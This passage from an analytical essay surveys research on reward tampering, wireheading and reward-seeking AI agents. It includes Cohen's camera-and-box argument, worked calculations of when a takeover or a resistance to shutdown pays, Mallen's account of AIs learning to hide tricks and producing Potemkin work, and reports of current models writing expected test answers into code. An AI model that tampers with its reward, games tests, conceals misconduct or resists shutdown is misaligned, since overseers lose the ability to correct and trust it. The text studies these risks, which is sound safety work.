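One option is to score the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called this observation-utility maximization. The history includes the moment when the robot covered the lens, so a suitable function could give no points for anything seen afterwards. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, then some function of the history gives the agent no advantage from tampering with its inputs. That function gives points only while the agent acts in that way. In their second grid, it would give points for one step up and one step right, followed by a stop. Anyone who could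 write such a function would usually find it easier to program the behaviour directly, so the result shows that a solution exists but doesn't make it practical.

The other proposal, from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), is to have the agent learn a model of its environment, including the parts it can't see, and to define its goal in terms of that model. The robot then uses its camera images as evidence about where the cans are, and the goal depends on where the model places them. Covering the lens with a photograph doesn't put any cans in the modelled bin. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard compares this to his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He can predict from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and he cares about them now.

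Hibbard acknowledged that this approach requires designers to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, and then match the specification to whatever structures the model turns out to contain. He concluded that this can't work in every conceivable environment but should work for agents people design to act in the physical world. An agent with a bad model will also fail in simpler ways, such as shooting itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

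Everitt and colleagues found the matching step harder than it sounds, because a model can store the same belief in different ways. One version of a model might store 90 per cent confidence that a can is in the bin as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A rule based on the first number would favour opposite behaviour in the two versions. So the proposal prevents input tampering only if the rule interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is close to the problem that Christiano and colleagues faced with the vault's reporter. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a 2013 survey of the literature, Yampolskiy judged that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

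### How far ahead, and for what purpose

Two robots that both care about the stored number may still differ in how far ahead they look. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per episode on average from ordinary work, and would earn 1 per episode if it controlled the computer. Taking control requires five whole episodes, during which it earns nothing. The robot gives up 4.5 points and then gains an extra 0.1 per episode, so it needs another 45 episodes to make up the loss. A robot that cares only about the current episode will never start, and neither will one that looks 20 episodes ahead, but one that looks 1,000 ahead will.

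Ring and Orseau's reward-maximizing agent counts rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and this window moves forward with the agent. Even a two-minute window therefore eventually extends past the end of the current run, whereas a robot that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from what happens afterwards. The expected return covers only one episode, so an agent that is literally inner-aligned on it cares about one episode at a time. But if nothing the robot does in one run can affect the next, a robot that cares about all its future reward will earn exactly the same reward in training as one that cares only about the current episode.

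A robot might also want reward as a means to something else. For example, it might seek the operator's approval so that the engineers leave its weights alone and it can pursue another goal later. Alignment researchers call an AI that performs well in training for this kind of reason a *schemer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model's reward-seeking *terminal* if it treats reward or approval as an end, and *instrumental* if it pursues approval to protect some other objective. Both kinds of robot try to please the operator while she is in charge, but if she loses her power over them, only the terminal reward-seeker still wants her approval.

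The table above describes only ends, which is why the offers have no further consequences. In real life, a robot that cares about tidiness might seize the button too. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes that as seeking power, not seeking reward. Someone who saw a robot take the button would need to know why before deciding which row of the table the robot belonged in.

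### Reward optimizers and reward-seekers

In Turner's example, a *reward optimizer* would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would make that choice too, unless they were really hungry. He doesn't think that people care mainly about reward, so an agent has to make such choices reliably to count as a reward optimizer.

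Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI define *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They chose this definition so they could measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. They also count approval from test graders and from monitors that watch a model after release, and they note that their usage is broader than most earlier ones. Reward-seeking can vary with the setting, so a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

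A schemer is a reward-seeker in this sense, but it needn't be a reward optimizer, because it would give up any amount of reward once reward stopped serving its plan. A model that switches from single to double quotation marks because it thinks the grader likes them is also seeking reward to some degree. It may never have to choose between reward and its task, and it might choose the task if it did.

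The newer definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires the model to represent the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore exclude a well-known AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Turner's definition doesn't require any representation of reward, so it can't exclude the AI on that ground. The test is instead whether the AI would follow the points if the designers moved them elsewhere. It would probably keep circling the old targets, which would mean it was pursuing targets and not reward.

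Evidence of reward-seeking therefore doesn't by itself refute Turner's claim that reward won't be the main thing trained systems value for its own sake. A model could score high on Højmark and colleagues' measure because it values approval above everything else, because it is scheming, or because it has a moderate habit of pleasing graders alongside other aims. Only the first would contradict Turner. But a developer may have good reason to worry about all three, since in each case the model might abandon what its developer wants when it believes the grader wants something else.

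### Which of the four Yudkowsky's sentence covers

Yudkowsky's sentence is about an AI that strongly optimizes the reward signal. That plainly includes the robot that cares about the stored number, and it also includes the robot that cares about approval if a deceived operator's approval counts. His earlier work suggests that he mainly meant the stored number. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, he argued, earlier than Ring and Orseau did, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Turner takes inner alignment the same way when he remarks that an algorithm that produced reward optimizers would solve it "in its literal form".

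The robot that applies the present rule to real events is a harder case. One could call it inner-aligned, since it pursues the rule that its designers wrote. But it isn't optimizing the signal, and it has no reason to deceive the operator to get a better score. If it did harm in pursuit of the rule, the fault would lie in the rule, as it lay in King Midas's wish. Yudkowsky's item 19, on pointing a system's goals at things in the world, applies more directly to this robot. The sentence doesn't cover the robot that wants a tidy office, since that robot ignores the signal whenever it conflicts with keeping the office tidy.

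He doesn't say how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that wants a high number for only the next two minutes fits his description as well as one that wants it for all time, but it has far less reason to remove the people who might one day switch it off.

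## Whether an agent that pursues reward would be catastrophic

Wanting a high number involves no hostility to people, so an AI that wants one becomes dangerous only if it would get more reward by harming people, or by taking control away from them, than by working for them. Yudkowsky relies here on *instrumental convergence*, the premise that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. In the introduction to MIRI's published version of his list, his example is an AI that wants paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but it could make paperclips out of the atoms in people's bodies. It would also want resources, better technology and, until it was nearly certain of winning, its programmers' trust.

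An AI that wants reward could also use most of those things, but it is less clear how much it would gain from them. A paperclip maximizer can always use more atoms, whereas the trash robot in its original design can earn a reward of at most 1 per run, which the operator could give it by pressing a button. Anyone who expects a superhuman version of this robot to be lethal has to explain why it would want more than to have the button pressed.

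### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. If people send this agent a large reward to show that they like something about the world, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and nothing it could observe would refute that. Michael Cohen went through the assumptions behind this result in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

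In his example, the designers have the accurate measure that Yudkowsky says they lack. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and it is always correct. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses about its reward. The *distal model* is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal model* is that it equals the number in the camera's image. The two numbers have always matched because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. But an agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model will try to control what the camera films.

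Cohen's case that an advanced agent will settle on the proximal model, and that people won't survive the result, needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks out information that is worth the cost.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
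5. Some sequence of actions open to it would take over the world, and it can find one.
6. It would beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of video games, each 50 times before moving to the next. To do very well, the agent must use its first few attempts at each game to guess what earns points and test those guesses. He argues that some difficult, valuable real-world work is similar, because the agent has to learn what it is supposed to achieve as it goes. A system with one narrow task might not need to make or test such guesses.

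A test is worth running only if the agent can use the answer for long enough. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a 1 per cent chance of being true. If that model is true, acting on it would raise the agent's reward from 0.9 to 1 per step, and running a test means losing one point of reward. The test increases expected total reward only if 0.01 × 0.1 × (steps remaining) is more than 1, so the agent must care about more than 1,000 further steps. If it gave the proximal model a one-in-a-billion chance, it would have to care about more than ten billion steps.

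Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that plan this way unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it. He doesn't claim that every agent must, and he says he has designed one that doesn't. He also describes a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the least favourable of the models it finds plausible. If it considers enough models, it avoids plans unlike anything it has tried, because at least one model will predict a bad outcome.

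The assumption about bias fails for a chess program. In its distal model, the program gets reward when it wins. Its proximal model involves a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and a result that someone could alter. The distal model is so much simpler that a rational agent wouldn't waste a move testing which model is right. However, an agent that does general work needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

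Designers could try to strengthen the bias. One interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could switch to a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is the number in the image except when the designers press a cancel button. He was interested in whether enough such measures could stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all.

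If the first four assumptions hold, the agent carries out the test. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, gets a reward equal to the number on the paper, and discards the distal model. The test must come out this way however accurate the box is, because the program reads the camera's image, not the box.

The agent's next step depends on what it wanted before the test. Cohen's agent wants reward, whatever turns out to determine it, so it now wants a high number in the image. A robot that already cared about a tidy office would learn from the same test only that someone can fake its reward.

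### Why a piece of paper would not be enough

An agent that wants a high number in the image could write "1" on the paper and leave it there, but people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen's interviewers asked why it wouldn't simply alter its own code or memory, which sounds easier than conquering the world. He answered that it might, but that setting a memory cell to the maximum today would do the agent little good if someone shut down the computer tomorrow. An agent that wants to keep getting reward for a long time also has to stop people from interfering.

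An agent that pursues reward has no obvious point at which to stop protecting it. Cohen and Hutter, in an article that The Decoder republished, argue that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera that reads its reward. Humans would then compete with it for all the usable energy on Earth and lose. When an interviewer objected that such precautions use up resources, Cohen said that people dislike wasting energy but that nobody knows how to build this dislike into the agent. The agent would still act to raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

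Other AIs might not be reliable guards. Cohen argues that if they also pursue reward, the most capable one can offer to take over and permanently secure reward for all of them, and the guards have no reason to refuse.

Cohen and Hutter ask readers to note how plausible each assumption is, but six plausible assumptions can be doubtful together. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only a 26 per cent chance that all six were. But they aren't independent. Good hypotheses, rational planning, the discovery of a way to take over and victory over humans all become more likely as an agent becomes more capable. The agent's initial bias and how much it gives up to run a test depend more on how people build it and what they ask it to do. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would violate the assumption about tests, because a test would use up a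 larger share of the time it cares about.

### How much the horizon matters

An invented example adds the risk of shutdown to the question of how far ahead an agent looks. Suppose an agent that obeys its developers earns 0.9 per step, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that they shut it down for good. It can expect about 100 steps, so obedience is worth about 90 in all. If it seized control, it would earn 1 per step with only a 0.01 per cent chance of shutdown, which is worth about 10,000. Suppose also that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt pays when

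p × 10,000 > 90

An agent that adds up all its future reward would try to seize control if its chance of success were above 0.9 per cent, so it would try even if it expected to fail 98 times out of 100.

Now suppose the agent cares about a single episode of 20 steps, and that seizing control takes 5 steps in which it earns nothing. An obedient agent earns a total reward of 18 if nobody interrupts it, or about 16.4 on average after accounting for the risk of shutdown. Seizing control earns at most 15, so the agent wouldn't try it even if success were certain.

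| Steps the agent cares about | Value of obeying | Value of a successful seizure | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16.4 | 15 | Never worth trying |
| 100 | 57 | 95 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 947 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 6,320 | 1.4% |
| No limit | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

For an agent with no limit, the risk of shutdown matters far more than the 0.1 of reward it misses at each step. If the developers raised its reward to 1 per step but kept the 1 per cent risk, obedience would be worth 100, and an attempt would still be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 1 per cent. If they kept the reward at 0.9 but cut the risk to 0.01 per cent, obedience would be worth 9,000, and the chance of success would have to be above 90 per cent. If they did both, the agent would have nothing to gain from an attempt.

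The example also assumes that shutdown counts as zero and that every other reward is positive. Subtracting 1 from every reward would make obedience earn −0.1 per step and seized control earn 0, the same as shutdown. The agent would then do just as well by getting itself shut down at once, which is easier than seizing control. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses this effect in an idealized agent that knows how its environment works, and finds that the range of possible rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. In episodes of fixed length that nobody interrupts, subtracting 1 from every reward wouldn't change which behaviour scores best. Training on such episodes might therefore not determine how the agent would respond to a threat of shutdown.

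An AI that gets its reward after a single small job probably can't take over in time, so short episodes seem to be a simple safeguard. But it isn't always clear where an episode ends. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. One transcript may contain several episodes, for example if a model does a piece of work and then earns a separate reward for reviewing it honestly. Many transcripts may also form one episode if their combined result determines a single reward. If an AI regards its entire deployment as one episode, takeover might be a practical way to get a high reward.

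An agent might care about even less than an episode. In basic policy gradient training, the algorithm reinforces an action taken at time *t* in proportion to its *return*, the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. In Mallen's analysis, every action then has the same return, so an AI that cares only about the return on its current action does the same work as one that cares about the whole episode. The first AI would be less likely to take over because it could do very little toward a takeover in a single action. Mallen finds this only somewhat reassuring, since the AI might still find a way to cooperate with itself across separate actions.

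Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent would take over the world if it cared only about reward in the next hour. But he points out that if the hour ends when a timer sends a signal, the agent may be able to extend the hour by blocking the signal. Engineers therefore need to ask how long it would take the agent to disable the timer.

Cohen's own design puts the agent and its operator in a sealed room, where the agent can act only by displaying text to the operator. The agent cares only about reward it receives before the door opens, but it can still learn from all its earlier sessions. Cohen admits that it might manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards. He considers that bad but not disastrous, since the agent has no motive to influence what the operator does after leaving the room.

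### Training against the tricks that people notice

Cohen's agent has to learn by experiment that its reward comes through a camera, but a language model may already know a good deal about graders from pretraining. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers a training plan she calls *human feedback on diverse tasks*, in which developers train one powerful neural network to master many difficult jobs at once, such as writing software, writing novels and playing games. She describes it as the most straightforward way she can imagine to build a world-transforming AI with very little new technique.

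*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen's 2026 essay for Redwood Research, develops the earlier essay and takes two arguments from Cotra. The first is that once an AI is confident enough that it can disempower people, it will probably find that doing so is the most effective way to achieve even modest aims. The second is that if developers train an AI not to do the bad things they catch it doing, it may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

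This could happen with the trash robot. Suppose the operator catches the robot covering the camera with a photograph and gives that run a 0. The robot might learn never to cover the camera, or it might learn to cover it only when she won't find out. Both lessons fit the 0, and a robot that learned the second would earn at least as much reward. Each further correction removes only tricks that she can detect. Mallen calls this a ratchet, because each round can leave a more patient AI that is harder to catch.

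Cotra's argument relies on fewer idealized assumptions than Cohen's, since it concerns a training recipe that companies could follow. But it also depends on a prediction about how a network generalizes from corrections, which the magic box wasn't meant to establish. And if the AI cares only about short episodes, the calculation above still applies, so being confident that it could take over wouldn't be reason enough to try if it would run out of time to collect the reward.

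### Cheap to satisfy, divided and noticeable

Mallen argues, in an analysis he describes as speculative, that AIs that pursue reward are safer than schemers in some important ways. His claims cover what he calls *fitness-seekers*, AIs whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. These include AIs that want reward in the current episode and AIs that just want developers to keep using them.

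One advantage is that many of these AIs would be easy to satisfy. A schemer with plans for the whole world can get what it wants only if people lose control of the world, whereas developers can easily give a reward-seeker a high score. Mallen calls an AI "satisfied" if it wouldn't take a substantial risk of losing what it has in order to get more. Even Cohen's agent might be satisfied in this sense. If it had only a one-in-a-million chance of missing out on full reward, it would reduce its chance of full reward by attempting a takeover that was more likely than that to fail.

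People would have to make the agent nearly that certain, which would be difficult. Suppose the developers promise the agent from the horizon example a full point per step with no limit, but it thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that they will break the promise and shut it down. The promise is then worth 1,000 points, so the agent still does better by seizing control if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Mallen expects sufficiently capable AIs to be tempted to *enforce the outcome* they want, because humans are unpredictable, especially during an upheaval in the balance of power. He finds it hard to imagine that AIs with long-term aims would trust people to keep respecting their interests once people have built far more powerful systems.

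If developers can secure an AI's cooperation with a small amount of reward, others could too. A person who wants power, or another AI with larger ambitions, could offer it reward for help against the developers. The promise would be credible if whoever made it looked able to win, because keeping it would take so few resources. Mallen calls this risk *manipulation*. He thinks, with much less confidence, that an AI might even help someone who has never contacted it, expecting whoever ends up in power to reward those who helped. An AI with no motive to start a takeover could join one in this way.

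The second advantage Mallen sees is that these AIs do not share a goal. All copies of a schemer may want the same long-term outcome, but a copy that cares only about reward in its own episode does not care how much reward the others get. It would report another copy's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so. A plot that needed thousands of copies, or several years, would therefore be harder to organize.

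Copies with separate aims can still cooperate if they all gain, much as the guards in Cohen's example accept the offer to secure everyone's reward. Developers might also give the copies a shared aim by accident. If developers keep training an AI during deployment, and reward each action for its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the AI may come to treat the deployment as a single episode. Its copies would then all have the same interest in a takeover.

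Mallen also expects people to notice something wrong before these AIs become dangerous. An AI that cares only about the current episode can't wait years for a better opportunity, and it has little reason to care if someone later finds out what it did. Developers could run what he calls an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer the AI full control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In theory, a reward-seeker with a short horizon would accept even if it knew the developers might then not release it, though it might not believe the offer.

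Cohen's prediction is quite different. He doubts that an agent too weak to take over would do anything that looks bad, because people would switch it off and it would lose all its later reward. The disagreement comes from how far ahead the agent looks, since a short-sighted agent doesn't care about later reward and so has no reason to hide bad behavior. A far-sighted agent has stronger motives both to take over and to conceal that aim. A clean record would thus be reassuring about a short-sighted agent but would be little evidence that a far-sighted one is safe.

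Yudkowsky makes a related objection in items 13 and 14 of the list MIRI publishes. He argues that many problems won't appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous, and that some may appear only when an AI has a real option to kill and replace its programmers.

People might also see the warning signs and continue developing AI anyway. Mallen points out that current AIs already write expected test answers directly into their code and play down problems in their work, and this hasn't stopped development. *Fitness-Seekers* describes how developers in a race would have to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned AI, training harder against the warning signs and risking hiding the problem, or falling behind their competitors.

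### Disasters that begin without a takeover

Mallen thinks the most pressing danger in the near term is *Potemkin work*, which doesn't require an AI to seize anything. An AI that pursues its grader's approval tries to do well only in ways that someone might check, so he names its work after the façades of a Potemkin village. Companies increasingly use AIs to develop further AIs, and some parts of that work are easier to check than others. Developers can run an experiment to see whether a new method makes a model more capable, but it is much harder to check whether an argument that the model will remain safe is sound.

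Careless work would therefore probably harm safety research more than capabilities research. A company could end up with a very capable new model and a convincing safety case that nobody had properly examined. This kind of disaster requires a grader that can be fooled, an AI that works for the grader's approval, and developers who rely on the work. It doesn't require a long horizon, so the 20-step agent could contribute to one.

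Mallen notes that AIs might do poor work of this kind for other reasons. They may never have received useful feedback on tasks that are hard to check, or they may not try hard at them. If people slowed AI development and did the safety research themselves, sloppy AIs might even help by giving them more time.

Mallen also worries about *unstable motives*. An AI that learned to want reward in training may find, once deployed, that nobody is assigning any. It might act as though it were still in training, fall back on some other motive, or reconsider what it wants, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. A very ambitious assignment or a series of lies to cover up an earlier mistake might also lead one copy of the AI to adopt a long-term goal.

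That copy could pass its goal on through shared notes, messages or code. A copy with a long-term goal has good reason to recruit others, whereas one that wants only its current reward has little reason to protect that motive in other copies. As an example of a trait spreading this way, Mallen cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. He thinks such spread is currently the most plausible way for an AI used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though still an implausible one.

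If this happened, the AI that caused the disaster would no longer be pursuing reward. This is a reason for caution about training reward-seekers, but it differs from the scenario Yudkowsky describes in item 18, where the AI keeps optimizing the reward signal.

### The premises each side needs

Yudkowsky's conclusion that such an AI would kill its operators follows only if the AI cares about enough future reward to make a takeover worthwhile, or cooperates across separate episodes. It must also have a good enough chance of success and believe that people can't or won't offer it anything nearly as secure. Greater intelligence would improve its chances and might make human promises look less reliable, but wouldn't by itself make the AI care about a longer future. Developers might change that by assigning it longer tasks.

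The case for expecting less danger depends on the AI's horizon staying short even as its tasks get longer, or on the AI trusting the people who promise it reward. Warning signs are a reliable safeguard only if developers respond by fixing the cause, even if a competitor pulls ahead. People must also be able to judge the work they depend on, because Potemkin work could cause disaster however short the AI's horizon is.

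Turner can accept either set of premises, because his objection is that they tell us little about the AIs that training produces.

Mallen thinks the safer properties provide only temporary protection. He expects a high risk of takeover if an AI still has these motives when it could easily take over. He isn't sure that such a capable AI would still have them, because more ambitious motives might have displaced them by then, or developers with plenty of AI labour might have learned to shape an AI's thinking directly.

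## Treating reward as evidence about a goal

The agents that might seize control to protect their reward all have high reward as their goal. Researchers who accept that reward is fallible have tried to design agents that pursue a different goal and treat reward as evidence about it, as a person treats a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. If a living-room thermometer shows 60°C, the owner decides that it is broken and doesn't open a window. In a forum comment, paul_dfr calls the textbook interpretation of reward *constitutive*, because the agent optimizes the signal itself. On the *evidential* interpretation, the agent only uses the signal to update its estimates of what is valuable.

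### A reward that is too good to be true

The robot that earns one point for every can in the bin starts a run with five cans on the floor. At the end, it can't see into the bin, but it considers three things that may have happened. In one, it has knocked the operator's camera, which now points at a poster of a recycling plant. The robot assigns each possibility a probability and makes an assumption about how likely a given reward would be if that possibility were true.

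| What may have happened | Before the reward | Chance of a reward of 5 | Chance of a reward of 40 | After a reward of 5 | After a reward of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five cans are in the bin | 60% | 95% | 0.1% | 97% | 5% |
| Cans are still on the floor | 38% | 5% | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Cans are still on the floor and the camera shows the poster | 2% | 1% | 50% | under 0.1% | 91% |

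Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the reward under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a reward of 40, the products are 0.0006, 0.00038 and 0.01. The first is about 5 per cent of the total, so the robot is nearly sure that it didn't do the job. A reward of 5 makes it nearly sure that it did.

A robot whose goal was the stored number would point the camera at the poster on every run. This robot has no reason to, since it knows in advance that counting cans on a poster reveals nothing about the floor. But its reasoning depends on the assumed probabilities and on knowing that there were only five cans. If its designers had omitted the poster from its model, a reward of 40 would have left its confidence at about 61 per cent, almost exactly where it started.

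### What a corrupted reward hides

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ask how well any agent can do when its reward may be wrong. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's sensor and produce the maximum reading. The paper measures an agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

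If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns G over *t* steps in the original, it earns *t* − G in the mirror image. If M and m are the most and the least that any agent could earn in the original, the agent's regret is M − G there and G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, which is the worst agent's regret in the original, so at least one of them is half of that or more. The household robot can't avoid this bound by baking cakes instead of showering, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

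Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, since it allows for the observed reward to have no connection to the true reward. Their next result is a bigger problem for the evidential approach. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even then, an agent that uses its reward purely as evidence can do almost as badly as possible.

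An agent might face 100 rooms whose displays show rewards from 0.01 to 1, in steps of 0.01. It visits them all and settles in the one it thinks best, say the room showing 1. In another world with the same displays, that room is really worth 0.01 and the room showing 0.01 is worth 1. Only two displays are wrong, but the agent still settles in the same room and loses 0.99 at every step. The proof shows that such worlds exist, not that they are likely, and an agent with sensible assumptions may never meet one. Still, treating reward as evidence isn't enough to make an agent safe.

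In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. The household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose that at most *q* states give corrupt information. The agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, since a majority of those must be right. If three states are corrupt, observing from seven is enough. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

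They thought that stories about human life, or careful evaluations back in the laboratory, could realistically meet these conditions. Ordinary reward meets them only if nothing is corrupt. However, the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the information. This is true of a sensor that fails in the shower, but not of a person with a mistaken opinion about showers, who will repeat it in every room. Yudkowsky's point about the systematic errors of raters therefore still holds.

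For agents that can't get richer data, Everitt and colleagues analyse a cruder remedy called *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is high enough. If at most 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, an agent that picks among states with an observed reward of at least about 0.97 has an average regret of at most about 0.06 per step. Picking at random keeps the agent from always choosing the state with the highest observed reward, which is where a corrupt reading is most likely to lead it.

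### Learning from what people do

An agent can also learn about its goal from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from what they do, usually on the assumption that they act roughly optimally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in using this directly to align a robot. First, the robot could adopt the person's reward function as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee every morning it would want coffee itself, when it should only learn that the person wants coffee. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, as the optimality assumption implies, isn't teaching the robot very well.

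Their alternative is a game for two players. The human knows a parameter θ, which determines what she values, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both receive the human's payoff, so the robot does well only by finding out what she wants, and she has a reason to help it do so.

In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each to the human, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that had no idea what θ was and assumed she was acting alone would then conclude that θ was below 0.5, probably well below, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. She can instead make one of each, worth 0.02 less, to show that she values the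 two almost equally. A robot that understands this will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

The human's teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared payoff, so neither has to be programmed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players can act optimally using only the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. Finding those actions still takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

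Some safety researchers argued that such a robot can't be misled by corrupt data because it has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Everitt and colleagues gave a counterexample with two states. In one state, a sensor fault makes the robot see the human choose to stay, whatever she does. Nothing the robot can observe in the example tells it whether she likes it there or the sensor is wrong. If the robot thinks faults are rarer than preferences, it stays there permanently. It ends up, without trying to deceive itself, in a state that a reward-maximizer might have chosen deliberately. They add that this example had to be much more contrived than the ones for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the cooperative robot may be less vulnerable.

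### Judging plans by the present rule

A simpler agent judges every plan by its current reward function, without inferring anything about its goal. It applies that function even to the parts of the plan that would happen after someone had changed it. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Such an agent has no motive to install a reward function that gives higher rewards, but it may or may not resist a correction.

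Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid of rocks and diamonds, where the settings wrongly reward rocks until the agent visits the user. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user, because its current rule favours rocks and it would stop collecting them once corrected. They also describe an agent that plans as if it would always follow its current rule. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek her out. It passes her on its way, gets the correction and then collects diamonds.

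They support these claims with their diagrams, in which arrows stand for causes. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the score it is maximizing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that in problems with a single decision, wherever such a chain exists, some choice of numbers that fits the diagram gives the agent the motive, so the diagram alone can't rule it out. For the agent that ignores future changes to its rule, no chain runs through those changes, so it has no motive to influence them. This depends on the rule being private. If others could read it, the agent might want to rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

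Neither agent doubts its present rule, even if the rule is wrong. Everitt and colleagues compare them with *direct learning* agents, a class that includes the cooperative robot. A direct learner pursues the rule its user intended and treats what she provides as evidence about that rule. If it knows she is trustworthy, it visits her as soon as it can. It tries to influence the information she provides only to make it more informative, but it might do so by interrogating her by force.

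### A hidden parameter behind the reward

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a talk on how reinforcement learning applies to natural agents, argued that people and animals already treat reward as evidence. Theorists want reward to be both a simple, innate signal that a brain can learn from and the thing the creature is ultimately trying to get. But if the signal from food or sex were the goal, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it, and love and science would only be means to it. If the goal were instead something learned, such as proving a theorem, the theory would have to explain what guided the learning.

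De Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about what he calls *basic value*, the quantity that the mind tries to estimate and maximize. A hidden parameter θ fixes this quantity. He compares reward signals to signals from the retina, which the brain uses to judge how far away an object is, although the judgment is about the object. A person who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, even without a new reward signal. Basic value is defined by its role in motivation, so he doesn't have to claim that anything in the world is objectively valuable.

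An agent could do this with Bayes' rule, as the trash robot did. De Font-Reaulx also shows that it could use *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method that corrects the estimated value V of a situation *s* after the agent receives a reward *r* and moves on to *s′*:

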